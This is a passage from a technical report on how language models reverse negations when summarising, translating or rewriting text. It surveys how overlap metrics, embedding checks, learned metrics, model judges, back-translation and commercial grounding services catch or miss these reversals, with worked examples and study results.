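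Negated questions in a general knowledge test later produced the same pattern. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example "The second law of thermodynamics tells us that heat doesn't flow from". Small models favoured the option that would have been correct without "doesn't" and gave the correct option their lowest confidence.

These results are now historical. They disproved the belief that scale always helps and, soon afterwards, the opposite belief, since anyone who extrapolated the downward trend in 2022 would have been wrong within months.

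### Size in more recent results

*This is not a Disimprovement* (Barreto and Jana, 2025) found that within a family of models, accuracy on negation correlated more closely with a model's attention to negation words than with its size. It also found that adding warnings to the prompt improved accuracy on one kind of negated item by up to 25.14%. Both results fit the second step, but the correlation does not show that more attention causes higher accuracy, and a model's size may affect how it distributes attention.

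The test by Hasan and colleagues shows that a trend with model size can mislead. Among the Gemma 3 models, the lower of a model's two accuracies, on "yes" questions and on "no" questions, mostly rises with size. But accuracy on the questions "Is it not correct that …?" and "Is it not valid to conclude that …?" peaks at 4 billion parameters and then falls.

| Gemma 3 | Lower of the two accuracies | Accuracy on "not correct" and "not valid" questions |
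|---|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 41.3% | 42.8% |
| 1 billion | 13.3% | 25.7% |
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 52.6% |
| 12 billion | 51.8% | 29.0% |
| 27 billion | 59.1% | 18.2% |

The larger models had probably learned to treat the questions in the last column as requests for agreement, which would explain why the results look like a new case of inverse scaling. The 27-billion-parameter model answered "yes" to these questions 77.5% of the time.

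The evidence for the second step is therefore mixed. Training and prompting can repair failures at a fixed model size, so size is not the only cause. But size also helps, both in the Gemma family and in the historical U-shaped curves. Nor are model size and the way models compute negation fully separate explanations, because a larger model may compute negation differently.

### Copying from a source

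One objection to the third step is that a model transforming a text can often copy the negation from its source. Nguyen and colleagues tested small open models and found that they kept the polarity of nearly every sentence they translated, including models that often fail on negated questions.

The inequality s < g may explain why copying is easier. A question about Spain's capital brings up a strong memory that the "not" has to overcome. For a sentence such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight", the model has no stored belief about whether the chapter will be finished, so g is close to zero and even a weak response to the "not" is enough.

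The reply should therefore fail when the source denies something the model has learned to expect. If a museum label states that Edison did not invent the light bulb, a model trained on thousands of sentences linking him to its invention may be biased towards saying that he did, as in the Madrid example. The difficulty models had in negating Wikipedia sentences without preserving their original meaning also suggests this.

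Older evidence shows that models can miscopy text for this reason. In Resisting Correction, another winner of the Inverse Scaling Prize, models had to repeat a sentence exactly, including any mistake in it, such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually repeated the mistake, but larger ones corrected it more often. Training models to follow instructions made the problem worse in two model families, although it had helped one of them with negated questions. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models have stronger expectations about what a sentence should say, which are harder to override.

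Those models date from 2023 or earlier, and the errors they corrected were misspellings, grammatical slips and altered quotations, not negations. Some model families also improved again at the largest sizes. A relevant test for reversals would ask current models to summarise or translate true but surprising denials, and compare the results with those for unsurprising denials of the same length. No published study appears to have done this.

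### From "not only size" to "never"

Even if the first three steps were sound, the fourth would follow only if scaling did not affect the cause. Zhang and colleagues found a turning point beyond which larger models did take negation into account, so a cause that lies in the computation can still disappear as models grow.

The word "alone" also makes the conclusion easy to accept. Besides scaling models, developers train them to follow instructions, let them reason before answering and can add methods such as the one Yoon and colleagues devised. The claim that scale by itself will not remove reversals could therefore be true even if the next generation of models makes hardly any.

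Liu and colleagues measured a large but uneven decline in the rate at which models reversed assigned positions. Newer and larger models usually reversed fewer, but GPT-5.4 reversed more than the older GPT-4.1, and every model reversed some.

Nobody has shown that scaling removes reversals, and tests of the present size are too small to show it. Bao and colleagues' perfect scores came from 480 questions per model, all built to the same pattern. Even with no errors in 480 independent tries, a model's true error rate could be as high as about 0.6%. Showing that a model reverses fewer than one statement in 100,000 would take about 300,000 checked statements without an error.

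### Fewer errors per statement, more statements

A falling error rate does not guarantee fewer errors. Hasan and colleagues point out that over a billion queries, raising the error rate by only 0.3 percentage points adds 3 million errors, and they put ChatGPT's traffic at about 2.5 billion queries a day. Only some of these queries ask for a summary, translation or edit, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

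The number of reversals that reach a reader unnoticed depends on three quantities:

unnoticed reversals = N × r × (1 − c)

N is the number of statements that models summarise, translate or edit, r is the share they reverse, and c is the share of reversals that somebody catches. The figures below are invented.

| | Statements (N) | Reversed (r) | Caught (c) | Unnoticed reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
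| Now | 1 million | 1% | 50% | 5,000 |
| Later | 20 million | 0.2% | 10% | 36,000 |

The later model reverses meaning one-fifth as often, but more than seven times as many reversals go unnoticed. With checking down to 10%, a 2.8-fold increase in volume would be enough to cancel out the improvement.

The individual reader is still better off, because the chance that a given statement is reversed and unnoticed falls from 0.5% to 0.18%. A patient deciding whether to trust one discharge letter should look at that chance, while a health service that has to deal with every injury caused by a wrong letter should look at the total number of unnoticed reversals.

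The argument from volume also depends on what the new text replaces. Model summaries that replace human ones add reversals but also remove those that people would have made, and nobody has measured the number of those human errors. When the summaries would not otherwise exist, all their reversals add to the total, but there are also more useful summaries.

The least certain of the three quantities is c. Better models could lower it, since readers have little reason to look at the source when the output is fluent and usually correct, though this is a conjecture about how readers behave. It is also the easiest of the three to change on purpose, because a hospital or a software company can decide how much to check without waiting for a better model.

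## What automatic metrics and model judges can see

Developers often check outputs with software instead of by hand. A factual-consistency metric scores how well a source supports an output. A model judge is a language model that reads an output, usually with its source, and grades it.

Automatic metrics and model judges can miss a reversal, or they can penalise a harmless negation, such as "The bone is not broken" when the source reads "The bone is intact". A checker that reacts to the word "not" itself may make both mistakes.

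### Word overlap

The oldest metrics count shared words. ROUGE (for summaries) and BLEU (for translations) compare an output with a reference text that a person wrote, but the same arithmetic works for a source. If the two texts have a and b words and share m of them, the simplest overlap score is

F1 = 2m / (a + b)

The score runs from 0, when the two texts share no words, to 1, when they use exactly the same words. Suppose the source is "The scan showed no sign of fracture."

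| Output | Shared words | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The scan showed sign of fracture. | 6 | 12/13 = 0.92 |
| No fracture was visible on the scan. | 4 | 8/14 = 0.57 |

The reversal scores far higher than the faithful output. Counting pairs of neighbouring words, as some versions of ROUGE do, widens the gap to 0.73 for the reversal and 0.17 for the faithful output. A missing word also lowers the score less as the text gets longer. A 100-word summary that loses one "not" and is otherwise identical still scores 0.995.

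Reordering the words of a claim can reverse its meaning. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) gives the example "The cat sat on a mat", against which overlap metrics score "The mat sat on a cat" higher than "My cat sat on a rug". The reversal in the student essay about self-driving cars was similar. "The benefits do not outweigh the drawbacks" and "The drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" contain the same words, so their F1 is 1.

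### Embedding similarity

Embedding metrics can recognise a paraphrase that shares few words with the original. They usually compare the embeddings of the two texts, the lists of numbers u and v, by their cosine:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that the usual definition of semantic similarity depends mainly on topic and leaves out negation. "The bridge is open" and "The bridge is not open" have the same topic, so a high score is correct by that definition. The mistake is using the score to decide whether two texts agree.

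Some software for AI agents uses cosine similarity to check a rewritten instruction against the original. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited one such check, which raises an alarm if the cosine falls below 0.60. It raised no alarm for any of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of them changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The lowest score among the 56 was 0.83, and the 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, so a stricter threshold would not have helped much.

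Frias also measured how well the scores separated each kind of error from the faithful rewrites. In the table, 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance, and 0 means every harmful rewrite scored as closer to the original than every faithful one.

| Change of meaning | First set of texts | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Quantity or unit changed | 0.16 | 0.07 |
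| Negation | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Constraint deleted | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Negation was not the worst case, although the two sets had only 26 and 30 harmful rewrites in total, so the figures are rough.

The scores fall below chance because people usually change only a word or two when they reverse a sentence, but change most of the words when they restate it faithfully. In Frias's texts, about 72% of the combined vocabulary of a natural reversal and its original appeared in both, compared with about 6% for a full restatement. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words, the two best of nine embedding set-ups separated them fairly well, at 0.79 to 0.90. Embeddings therefore hold some information about reversals, but differences in wording usually hide it. The best threshold also shifted by 0.11 to 0.56 depending on how similar the wording of the texts was, so no single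 cutoff works for both a light edit and a free summary.

The same weakness can remove information from the source before a model reads it. Some systems delete near-duplicate passages to save space. For example, LangChain, a popular toolkit, has a filter that removes passages whose cosine similarity to another passage is above 0.95. In Frias's tests, this filter dropped the passage that disagreed with another one 20% to 90% of the time, depending on the set-up. If the deleted passage was a correction, even a faithful summary of the remaining text would repeat the mistake.

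### Learned metrics from 2021 to 2023

A learned metric is a model trained to predict how people would rate a text. BLEURT, for example, is built on BERT and trained on human ratings of translations. Researchers tested such metrics by making small changes to good texts and checking whether the score fell. These studies are dated, but they show how the metrics came to include negation.

Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, compared 25 metrics with the ratings of 15 people. With h for the human score and f for the metric's, both between 0 and 1, they calculated

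deviation = (h after − h before) − (f after − f before)

When Sai and colleagues added negations or antonyms to translations, BLEURT and two embedding metrics, BERTScore and MoverScore, deviated substantially from the human ratings. All three were among the best metrics by the usual test of agreement with human ratings. The deviation is the change in the human rating minus the change in the metric's score. For example, if an added "not" lowers the human rating from 1 to 0.2 but the metric's score only from 1 to 0.9, the deviation is −0.8 − (−0.1) = −0.7, so the metric has missed most of the damage.

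*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does not list negation among the weaknesses it found, which seems to contradict this, but its test was easier. A metric passed if its score kept falling as the researchers negated more sentences, however small the drop. A metric whose score went from 0.95 to 0.94 would have passed this test and done badly on Sai and colleagues'.

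In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) collected about 69,000 sentence pairs, half of them reversals and half paraphrases. They trained a small version of BLEURT to score the reversals 0 and the paraphrases 1, and called the result NegBLEURT. They then compared it with an ordinary BLEURT on translations containing deliberate errors. Higher figures mean a stronger reaction to the errors.

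| Error | BLEURT | NegBLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Antonym | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Number replaced | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Wrong gender | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Unrelated translation | 0.81 | 1.64 |

BLEURT was about five times as sensitive to an unrelated translation as to a negation. For NegBLEURT the ratio was less than two, but it barely responded to wrong genders. The same training made an embedding model more sensitive to negation but worse at finding relevant documents, and its retrieval score fell from 43.1 to 36.1. Training on pairs like these may also teach a metric to treat a "not" in only one of the two texts as an error, so that it would penalise "not broken" where the other text has "intact".

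### Metrics based on inference or questions

More recent consistency metrics compare the output with its source, so they need no human-written reference. Some use a model trained for NLI. For long documents the process usually has four steps:

1. Split the summary into sentences.
2. For each sentence, use embeddings to find the most similar passages in the source.
3. Score how well each passage supports the sentence and keep the highest score.
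4. Average the scores of all the sentences.

The weakness of embeddings is useful in step 2, because a search for "The patient has a fever" should easily find "The patient has no fever", which is the passage the checker needs. The search is harder for a sweeping denial such as "No other significant symptoms", because the symptom that disproves it may share no words with it.

Step 3 can hide a lost retraction. If a plant reported a leak on Monday and withdrew the report on Tuesday, Monday's passage fully supports "The plant had a leak". The metric keeps that score and discards the lower one from Tuesday's passage. Step 4 can hide any single error by averaging. If 11 sentences score 0.9 and one reversed sentence scores 0.05, the summary averages 0.83. With 42 sentences at 0.9 and the same reversed sentence, it averages 0.88. To find reversals, a checker should look at the lowest sentence score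 rather than the average.

Question-based metrics generate questions about the summary, answer them from both the summary and the source, and compare the answers. Whether they catch a reversal depends on the questions and on how they compare the answers. "What did the scan show?" gives "no sign of fracture" from one text and "sign of fracture" from the other, but a metric that compares answers by word overlap would score the pair 0.86 out of 1. "What did the doctor use to look for a fracture?" gives "a scan" from both texts, so it doesn't reveal the reversal.

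UniEval is a simpler kind of model judge that asks a trained model yes-or-no questions about a text and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. In a test by He and colleagues, it gave a consistency score of 0.857 to a "summary" that contained no facts, only a statement that it was coherent, consistent and relevant. A real summary scored 0.859.

An NLI model does not reliably solve the problem either. When Frias replaced the embedding check with one, it scored 0.83 at separating harmful from faithful rewrites on the first set of texts but only 0.53 on the second, where chance is 0.5. Testing on the first set alone would have overestimated its performance on the second.

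### Harmless negations in a 2025 stress test

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, looked for the opposite failure, where a metric's score changes substantially although the meaning does not. They had GPT-4o reword human-written summaries in seven ways meant to preserve the meaning, including "logically equivalent negations", and scored the results with six metrics.

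| Metric | Legal summaries, original | Legal, negated | Story summaries, original | Stories, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

MiniCheck and UniEval scores barely changed when text was paraphrased, but fell by about half when GPT-4o added negations. Mujahid and colleagues conclude that the metrics handle logically equivalent negation poorly.

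That conclusion is doubtful, because many of the negations were not equivalent. The first change in the published example, from "expensive" to "not … inexpensive", is sound. But the rewrite also changes a statement that certain systems learn from observations of fluid dynamics to one that they "do not learn" from them, and it changes "remains unsolved" to "remains solved". GPT-4o's instructions strictly prohibited changing the meaning, so the stress test is an accidental example of a model reversing statements while rewording a text.

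An NLI model compared the rewrites with the originals and labelled 54% to 68% of the sentences in the negated summaries as contradictions, against at most 5% for any other kind of rewording. Mujahid and colleagues suggest that a sentence can look contradictory on its own even when the whole summary keeps its meaning. That may be true of some sentences, but it cannot explain the two reversals above. Nobody checked the rewrites by hand, so it is unclear how much of the fall in MiniCheck's score was justified. If most of the flagged sentences were real reversals, MiniCheck and UniEval did well and the metrics whose scores hardly changed did badly.

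A fair test would need people to sort the negated sentences into those that keep the original meaning and those that reverse it. The metric should then lower its score only for the reversals.

### Small judges and negated text

Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, tested whether small open models can judge negated text. To build their dataset, NegHalu, they took items from three existing tests in which a model must decide whether a text contains a hallucination. GPT-4o added exactly one "not" to each text, which made true claims false and false claims true. After three further runs of GPT-4o checked each item, 1,950 of the 6,257 remained. The researchers read all of these and corrected a few.

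The table covers the 1,200 items that came from one of the three tests. A third of them were summaries.

| Model | Accuracy on summaries, original | Accuracy on summaries, negated | Hallucinations recognised in all negated items | Faithful texts recognised in all negated items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 47.5% | 46.3% | 84% | 13% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70% | 31% |
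| Mistral, 7 billion | 59.5% | 51.3% | 96% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 56.3% | 46.8% | 78% | 6% |

The models did about as well as chance on negated text because they labelled nearly everything with an added "not" as a hallucination. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help.

Some of the apparent false alarms may have been reasonable. Switching the label is right only if the original text contradicted its source. If a source never mentions a singer's pets, "She has a dog" and "She does not have a dog" are both unsupported. The checks should have removed such items, but GPT-4o both wrote and checked the negations, and may have made the same mistake twice. The models tested are also small and date from 2023 to 2025, so their accuracy is weak evidence of what the strongest current models can do.

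### Present errors and missing facts

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), some of whom had tested the three commercial scribes, examined stronger judges in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They made pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one error. The flawed note lacked a fact from the consultation in 293 pairs and had an added or altered fact in 202. They tried eight ways of instructing a judge from OpenAI's GPT family and measured how often it scored the flawed note below the correct one, counting ties as half.

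| Type of error | Share of pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Added or altered content | 79% to 94% |
| Missing content | 50% to 63% |

Guessing would give 50%. A judge from Google's Gemini family showed the same gap. Fox and colleagues do not report reversals separately, but judges should find them more easily than omissions, because a reversal leaves a sentence to check.

This is a problem for context compaction, where a missing prohibition can work like a reversal. Asking a judge whether a summary has left out anything important would be close to useless. Listing the facts first and checking them one by one helps, but the best version of this method caught 36.9% of notes with a missing fact while wrongly flagging 6.2% of correct notes. The CONPACT test of compaction avoided the problem because its judge looked for one named constraint at a time.

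The high scores for altered content come from comparing a flawed note with a correct version of the same note, which no hospital would have. Fox and colleagues also tested the best of their eight designs on single medical texts that doctors had labelled, without any source document. It found 51% of the errors when the threshold was set to wrongly flag 10% of correct texts. Telling the judge to check for completeness as well raised detection at its default threshold from 88% to 97%, but raised false alarms from 53% to 73%. The instruction only made the judge flag more texts, much as the review standard changed the counts for the three scribes.

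*Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that researchers should use a judge's known error rates to correct the rates it reports. If a judge flags a share q of all notes, finds a share d of the flawed ones and wrongly flags a share w of the correct ones, then

true share of flawed notes = (q − w) / (d − w)

If a judge with d = 50% and w = 10% flags 12% of notes, an estimated 5% are flawed. If it flags 10%, the estimate is zero. With a weak judge, a small change in the number of flags can therefore change the estimate a lot.

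### What a judge reads, and who wrote it

Model judges do better when they can read the source. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), three judges looked for errors with and without it. With the source, their F1 scores, which combine the share of errors found with the share of flags that were right, rose from 0.19 to 0.34, from 0.19 to 0.38 and from 0.22 to 0.48.

Extra material can also mislead a judge. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges could tell if a cited document was still in force or had been replaced. Given an accurate record from the publisher, they did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers deleted some entries from the record, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations than they had from the texts alone, usually without mentioning the conflict. This happened even when the record stated only that it listed no replacement.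 A judge that receives a list of approved facts along with the source might likewise follow the list where the two disagree.

A model judge can also misjudge a summary when it has the right text. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test built on Korean court cases, describes a ruling in which the Supreme Court rejected an appeal court's reasoning and sent the case back. The model A.X 3.1 Light accepted a summary that said the Supreme Court had upheld that reasoning. The reversal was plausible because the summary used concepts that often come up in such disputes. This single case does not show how often model judges accept reversed rulings.

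A judge may also share the weaknesses of the model that wrote the text. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, warns that a GPT-based judge may give high scores to GPT-written notes because neither model recognises certain errors. In 2022, He and colleagues found a related bias, in which metrics built on one family of models favoured text by that family. GPT-5.4, which misread some of its own debate arguments, might also miss mistakes in its own work.

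### Injected errors and real reversals

Most tests of metrics and judges use errors that a rule or a model has inserted. He and colleagues turned "She went" into "She did not go", Sai and colleagues turned "It will rain on Monday" into "It will not rain on Monday", and every NegHalu item has one added "not". The older translation systems more often made the opposite mistake of dropping a negation. A checker that treats "not" as a sign of an error would do well on tests that add negations but miss most dropped ones. Mistral recognised 96% of the hallucinations in NegHalu's negated items and could be that kind of checker.

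Rules can also produce something weaker than a reversal. The negation program by Anschütz and colleagues changes "I'm very hungry" to "I'm not very hungry", which could still mean the speaker is fairly hungry. A metric that lowers its score only slightly for such a pair may be right.

The reversals that models make when they summarise are often more complicated than an injected "not". They include sweeping denials, withdrawn decisions recorded as final and planned tests recorded as done. A checker can usually find an injected "not" by comparing two sentences, but finding these reversals can require reading several parts of the source. He et al. acknowledge that their synthetic errors cover real ones poorly.

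Repetition makes some injected errors easier to find too. Fox and colleagues checked 1,791 facts in their corrected notes and found that 32% appeared in more than one place. If a rule reverses only one mention, the note contradicts itself, and a judge could notice the contradiction without reading the transcript. A model that misunderstood the consultation might make the same mistake in every mention.

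Injected errors are fairly similar to the negations dropped in translation, at least when the rule deletes a negation cue, but they are a poor match for the reversals in medical summaries. They are therefore mainly useful for ruling out checkers, since a metric that cannot detect a simple added "not" is unlikely to detect a withdrawn decision.

Real reversals would be better test material, but nobody appears to have collected enough of them. The doctors who checked GPT-4's notes marked 56 negations, and the 2026 study of scribes kept 24 polarity errors. If a judge caught 72 of the combined 80, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 81% to 95%. At 81% it would miss almost four times as many reversals as at 95%.

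## Finding reversals in a working pipeline

A pipeline is the chain of steps that takes a text from its source to its readers. An organisation that uses a language model in one, for example to summarise clinic notes, can check for reversals before anyone relies on the output. The most direct check compares the two texts claim by claim:

1. Split the source and the output into single claims.
2. Match each claim in one text with its counterpart in the other.
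3. Compare the negation cues and their scope in each pair.
4. Test each pair for contradiction.
5. Send the doubtful pairs to a person, with both passages shown.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system for hospital summaries that uses fixed rules instead of a language model as the checker. On 3,786 claims from 104 summaries, it had a precision of 0.89 (the share of its positive verdicts that were right) and a recall of 0.82 (the share of true cases it found). These figures cover numbers, dates and drugs as well as negations. Clinicians reviewed the claims from step 1, so a fully automatic version would probably do worse.

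### What each step misses

Splitting a text can separate a claim from the words that change its meaning. If a text proposes a splint and later withdraws the proposal, a passage containing only the proposal seems to support the statement "Splint applied". Conditions and corrections should therefore stay with the claims they affect.

Matching usually relies on embeddings. The system by Zeba and colleagues always picks the closest claim in the patient's record, however poor the match. If the record never mentions antibiotics, "patient treated with antibiotics" might be paired with a claim about a scan. The later rules should reject that pair, but they cannot recover a contradicting claim that the matching step missed. Sweeping denials are especially at risk of being missed, so a checker should look at several candidate passages.

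Long sources are also a problem for NLI models. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) found that models processing a source and its summary in one pass were unusable for checking summaries. They had to truncate the source, so they missed single altered facts that depended on the missing part. Checking sentence by sentence worked better but took about 20 times as much computation.

Comparing cues is cheap but unreliable, as four invented pairs show.

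| Source | Output | Same number of cues? | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient is not allergic to penicillin. | The patient is allergic to penicillin. | No | Yes |
| The stitches are intact. | The stitches are not torn. | No | No |
| The doctor reduced the dose. | The doctor increased the dose. | Yes | Yes |
| The patient may not drive until 4 May. | The patient may drive from 4 May. | No | No |

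A checker that only counted cues would get the first pair right and the other three wrong. It would flag a correct antonym and miss a wrong one. Comparing scope as well helps when both texts contain the cue but apply it to different things.

The contradiction test in step 4 should correct most of these mistakes, but Frias found that an NLI model that works well on one set of texts can do little better than chance on another. A checker should therefore send a pair to a person when step 4 finds a contradiction or when steps 3 and 4 disagree.

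### Asking questions and translating back

Another method is to have a model answer the same questions from the source and from the output. If the answer to "Is the patient allergic to penicillin?" is "no" from the notes and "yes" from the summary, the summary contains a reversal. "Not stated" has to be a possible answer, or the model may guess. The questions should be affirmative, because many models repeat their original answer when a question is negated. This method misses reversals that no question covers.

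For translations, a second system can translate the output back into the source language, so that someone who reads only that language can compare it with the original. But the second system may correct the error as it translates. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) tested this on farm machinery manuals in 24 languages, using 5,332 planted errors. These included 988 removed negations, such as "must not be connected" changed to "may be connected".

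Oksanen compared back-translation with a direct checker, which read the English text and its translation together and reported any difference. Oksanen tested both with EuroLLM-1.7B, a small open model, before and after training it on the manufacturer's other manuals, and used fixed rules rather than a human reader to judge whether a back-translation revealed the error.

| | Back-translation, before training | Back-translation, after | Direct checker, before | Direct checker, after |
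|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed negations found | 85% | 66% | 28% | 98% |
| Words replaced by their opposites found | 70% | 60% | 17% | 93% |
| Weakened obligations found | 94% | 30% | 20% | 96% |
| Unmodified passages flagged | 24% | 17% | 19% | 3% |

Training raised the back-translation model's quality scores but made its output worse at revealing errors. The model had learned what English manuals usually contain and restored the usual wording where the translation had changed it. In one case, it translated an Estonian passage with a planted "should" as "Used oil must be collected", which concealed the error. An organisation that picks the back-translator with the best quality scores could therefore pick the one that reveals the fewest reversals.

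The direct checker did much better on planted errors, but it also flagged 20 of 500 passages from unmodified Finnish translations, and only one of those differed from the English. Nine of the false alarms reported a missing negation where the translator had used positive or restrictive wording. The other ten came from an ordinary Finnish word for "must" that the checker treated as "should".

Earlier studies of people using back-translation had mixed results. Oksanen cites one in which back-translation helped doctors catch a critical error in a medication instruction more often than an automatic quality score did. In another, with 52 users, it made people more confident in their translations without making the translations better.

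### Radiology reports translated from German

Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent but not fail-safe*, tested whether automatic scores can pick out the translations that need human review. They took 310 reports written at Heidelberg University Hospital in June and July 2025 and translated them into English with DeepL, a commercial translation service. Eight radiologists, six of them still in training, compared the translations with the originals, scored each from 1 (unusable) to 5 (excellent) and corrected the wording. All eight reviewed the same 30 reports, and one radiologist reviewed each of the other 280, for a total of 520 evaluations.

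About 65% of the evaluations were good or excellent, and 11% were poor or unusable. The serious errors included changing a German term for increased sclerosis, a hardening of tissue, to "multiple sclerosis", and changing a joint within a finger or toe to one at the base of a toe.

The radiologists hardly agreed on the scores (0.078, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their corrected texts were much more alike, with a word-overlap score of 83 out of 100. But some of that overlap comes from words that nobody changed, because all eight had started from the same DeepL text.

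Seibold and colleagues then measured how well automatic scores separated the reports that needed review from the rest. They used the area under the curve (AUC). Take every possible pair of one report that needs review and one that does not:

AUC = (pairs ranked correctly + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

An AUC of 1 means that every report needing review ranks above every report that doesn't, and random ranking would give 0.5. A report counted as needing review if at least one of the eight readers scored it 1 or 2. Of the 30 shared reports, 18 met this criterion and 12 did not, which gives 18 × 12 = 216 pairs to compare.

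None of the methods was reliably better than chance. Their AUCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.65, or about 111 to 141 pairs ranked correctly, where chance would give 108. The methods included BLEU and other standard metrics, two model judges (Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1) and even the share of words the radiologists had edited.

This is a weak test of the judges, because one strict reader was enough to mark a report as needing review. When Seibold and colleagues required low scores from at least two readers, 8 reports qualified, and the AUCs rose to 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.77 for GPT-5.1. The standard metrics stayed between 0.50 and 0.64. With only 30 reports, either judge's true AUC could be from about 0.6 to above 0.9.

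A score for a whole report also doesn't show a reviewer where to look. Seibold and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict which 16-token passages a radiologist would edit, using the 280 other reports and artificial errors, some with altered negation. On the 601 passages in the shared reports, it had an AUC of 0.731 for passages that at least six of the eight readers had edited, which means it would rank such a passage above one of the others about 73% of the time. That could help a reviewer decide what to read first, but it isn't accurate enough to justify skipping the rest. Nobody has tested whether the marking saves time or prevents errors.

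The study does not give a rate of reversals. In a side comparison of several translation systems on the 30 shared reports, errors in negation or uncertainty occurred, but less often than errors in terminology, abbreviations, anatomy or diagnosis. The passage-marking model uses embeddings, which often change little when a sentence is negated, and the study does not report the model's results for negation errors separately.

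### A second model as checker

A second language model can do several of the five steps at once, but some models find many more errors than others. *InFi-Check* (2026) reports that models trained to check facts found 91% to 93% of planted errors, while the best general model, given one worked example in its prompt, found 60%. The trained checkers sometimes flagged acceptable shortening, such as replacing a list with one example.

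Results from models that review scientific manuscripts are less encouraging. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the systems found from under 3% to about 70% of the planted errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on 145 errors, some of which turned a rise into a fall or a fall into a rise. Neither model found any of these reversed trends when asked for an ordinary review. Telling the models to verify the manuscript raised the share of all errors found from 12.1% to 22.2%.

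Those reviewers had to find errors within one document. A model that checks a summary also has the source, which should make reversals easier to spot. The checker should still get a specific question, such as whether the two passages can both be true, instead of a request for general comments.

Some systems let a model correct its own output after a check. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Kuthpadi Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) tried this with summaries by Llama 3.1 8B, and clinicians counted the remaining errors.

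| Method | All errors | Statements that contradict the source |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 29 | 8 |
| Revision without a detector | 31 | 2 |
| Revision guided by MedCAT, which matches medical terms | 25 | 1 |
| Revision guided by a model with a list of error types | 22 | 5 |
| Further training on the revised summaries | 15 | 8 |

The counts are small, but they show that a method can halve the total number of errors without removing any contradictions. Revision without a detector removed most of the contradictions but slightly increased total errors. A developer who wants fewer reversals therefore has to count them separately from other errors.

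### Commercial grounding checks

Several large companies sell "grounding checks", which automatically test whether a text agrees with its source. The companies' documentation describes several limits that matter for finding reversals.

A single score for a whole response can hide a single error. Google's support score rises with the fraction of claims that the source supports, according to Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for programmers. One reversal among 40 claims would lower that fraction only from 1 to 0.975. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a check that gives the whole response one grounding score and blocks it if the score falls below a threshold set by the customer. Neither score shows which sentence is wrong, although Google's service can also report on individual claims. Google's system skips claims that it classifies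 as not needing a check, according to Rust Digger's *grounded generation service.proto*, a copy of the interface definition.

The checks also restrict length and language. AWS accepts 100,000 characters of source but only 5,000 of output, so a long summary has to be checked in pieces. Its default version supports English, French and Spanish and lowers the score for reasonable inferences. A newer version tolerates reasoning and scores different wordings of the same meaning more consistently, which should reduce false alarms about antonyms. Google Cloud limits the text being checked to 4,096 tokens, according to its Japanese guide, *RAG でグラウンディングを確認する*.

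Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* covers summaries and answers to questions, and only in English, so it can't be used to check most translations. In March 2025, a user on Microsoft's forum reported that a preview version gave wrong results, without an error message, for texts over 750 characters, although the documented limit was 7,500 (J C, 2025, *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy*). Before relying on any such service, a customer should submit a long text with a known reversal near the end.

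Fast settings often leave out details a reviewer needs. Microsoft's quick mode returns only a verdict, while its slower mode explains which passages are unsupported. OpenAI's *hallucination detection* describes a check that by default returns a flag and a confidence figure, but not the statements that triggered the flag. Microsoft also offers automatic correction in preview, which is convenient when the flag is right but could replace a faithful sentence with a false one when the flag is wrong.

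AWS and Microsoft do not give a detection rate for reversals on these pages, so customers have to measure it themselves.

### Copying critical sentences unchanged

An organisation can prevent reversals in a few sentences by not letting the model rewrite them. Software can copy lines about allergies, drug doses and prohibitions from the source into the summary, then check that each line matches the source exactly. This check raises no false alarms and requires no judgement about meaning. Similarly, a separate list can preserve a user's constraints through context compaction.

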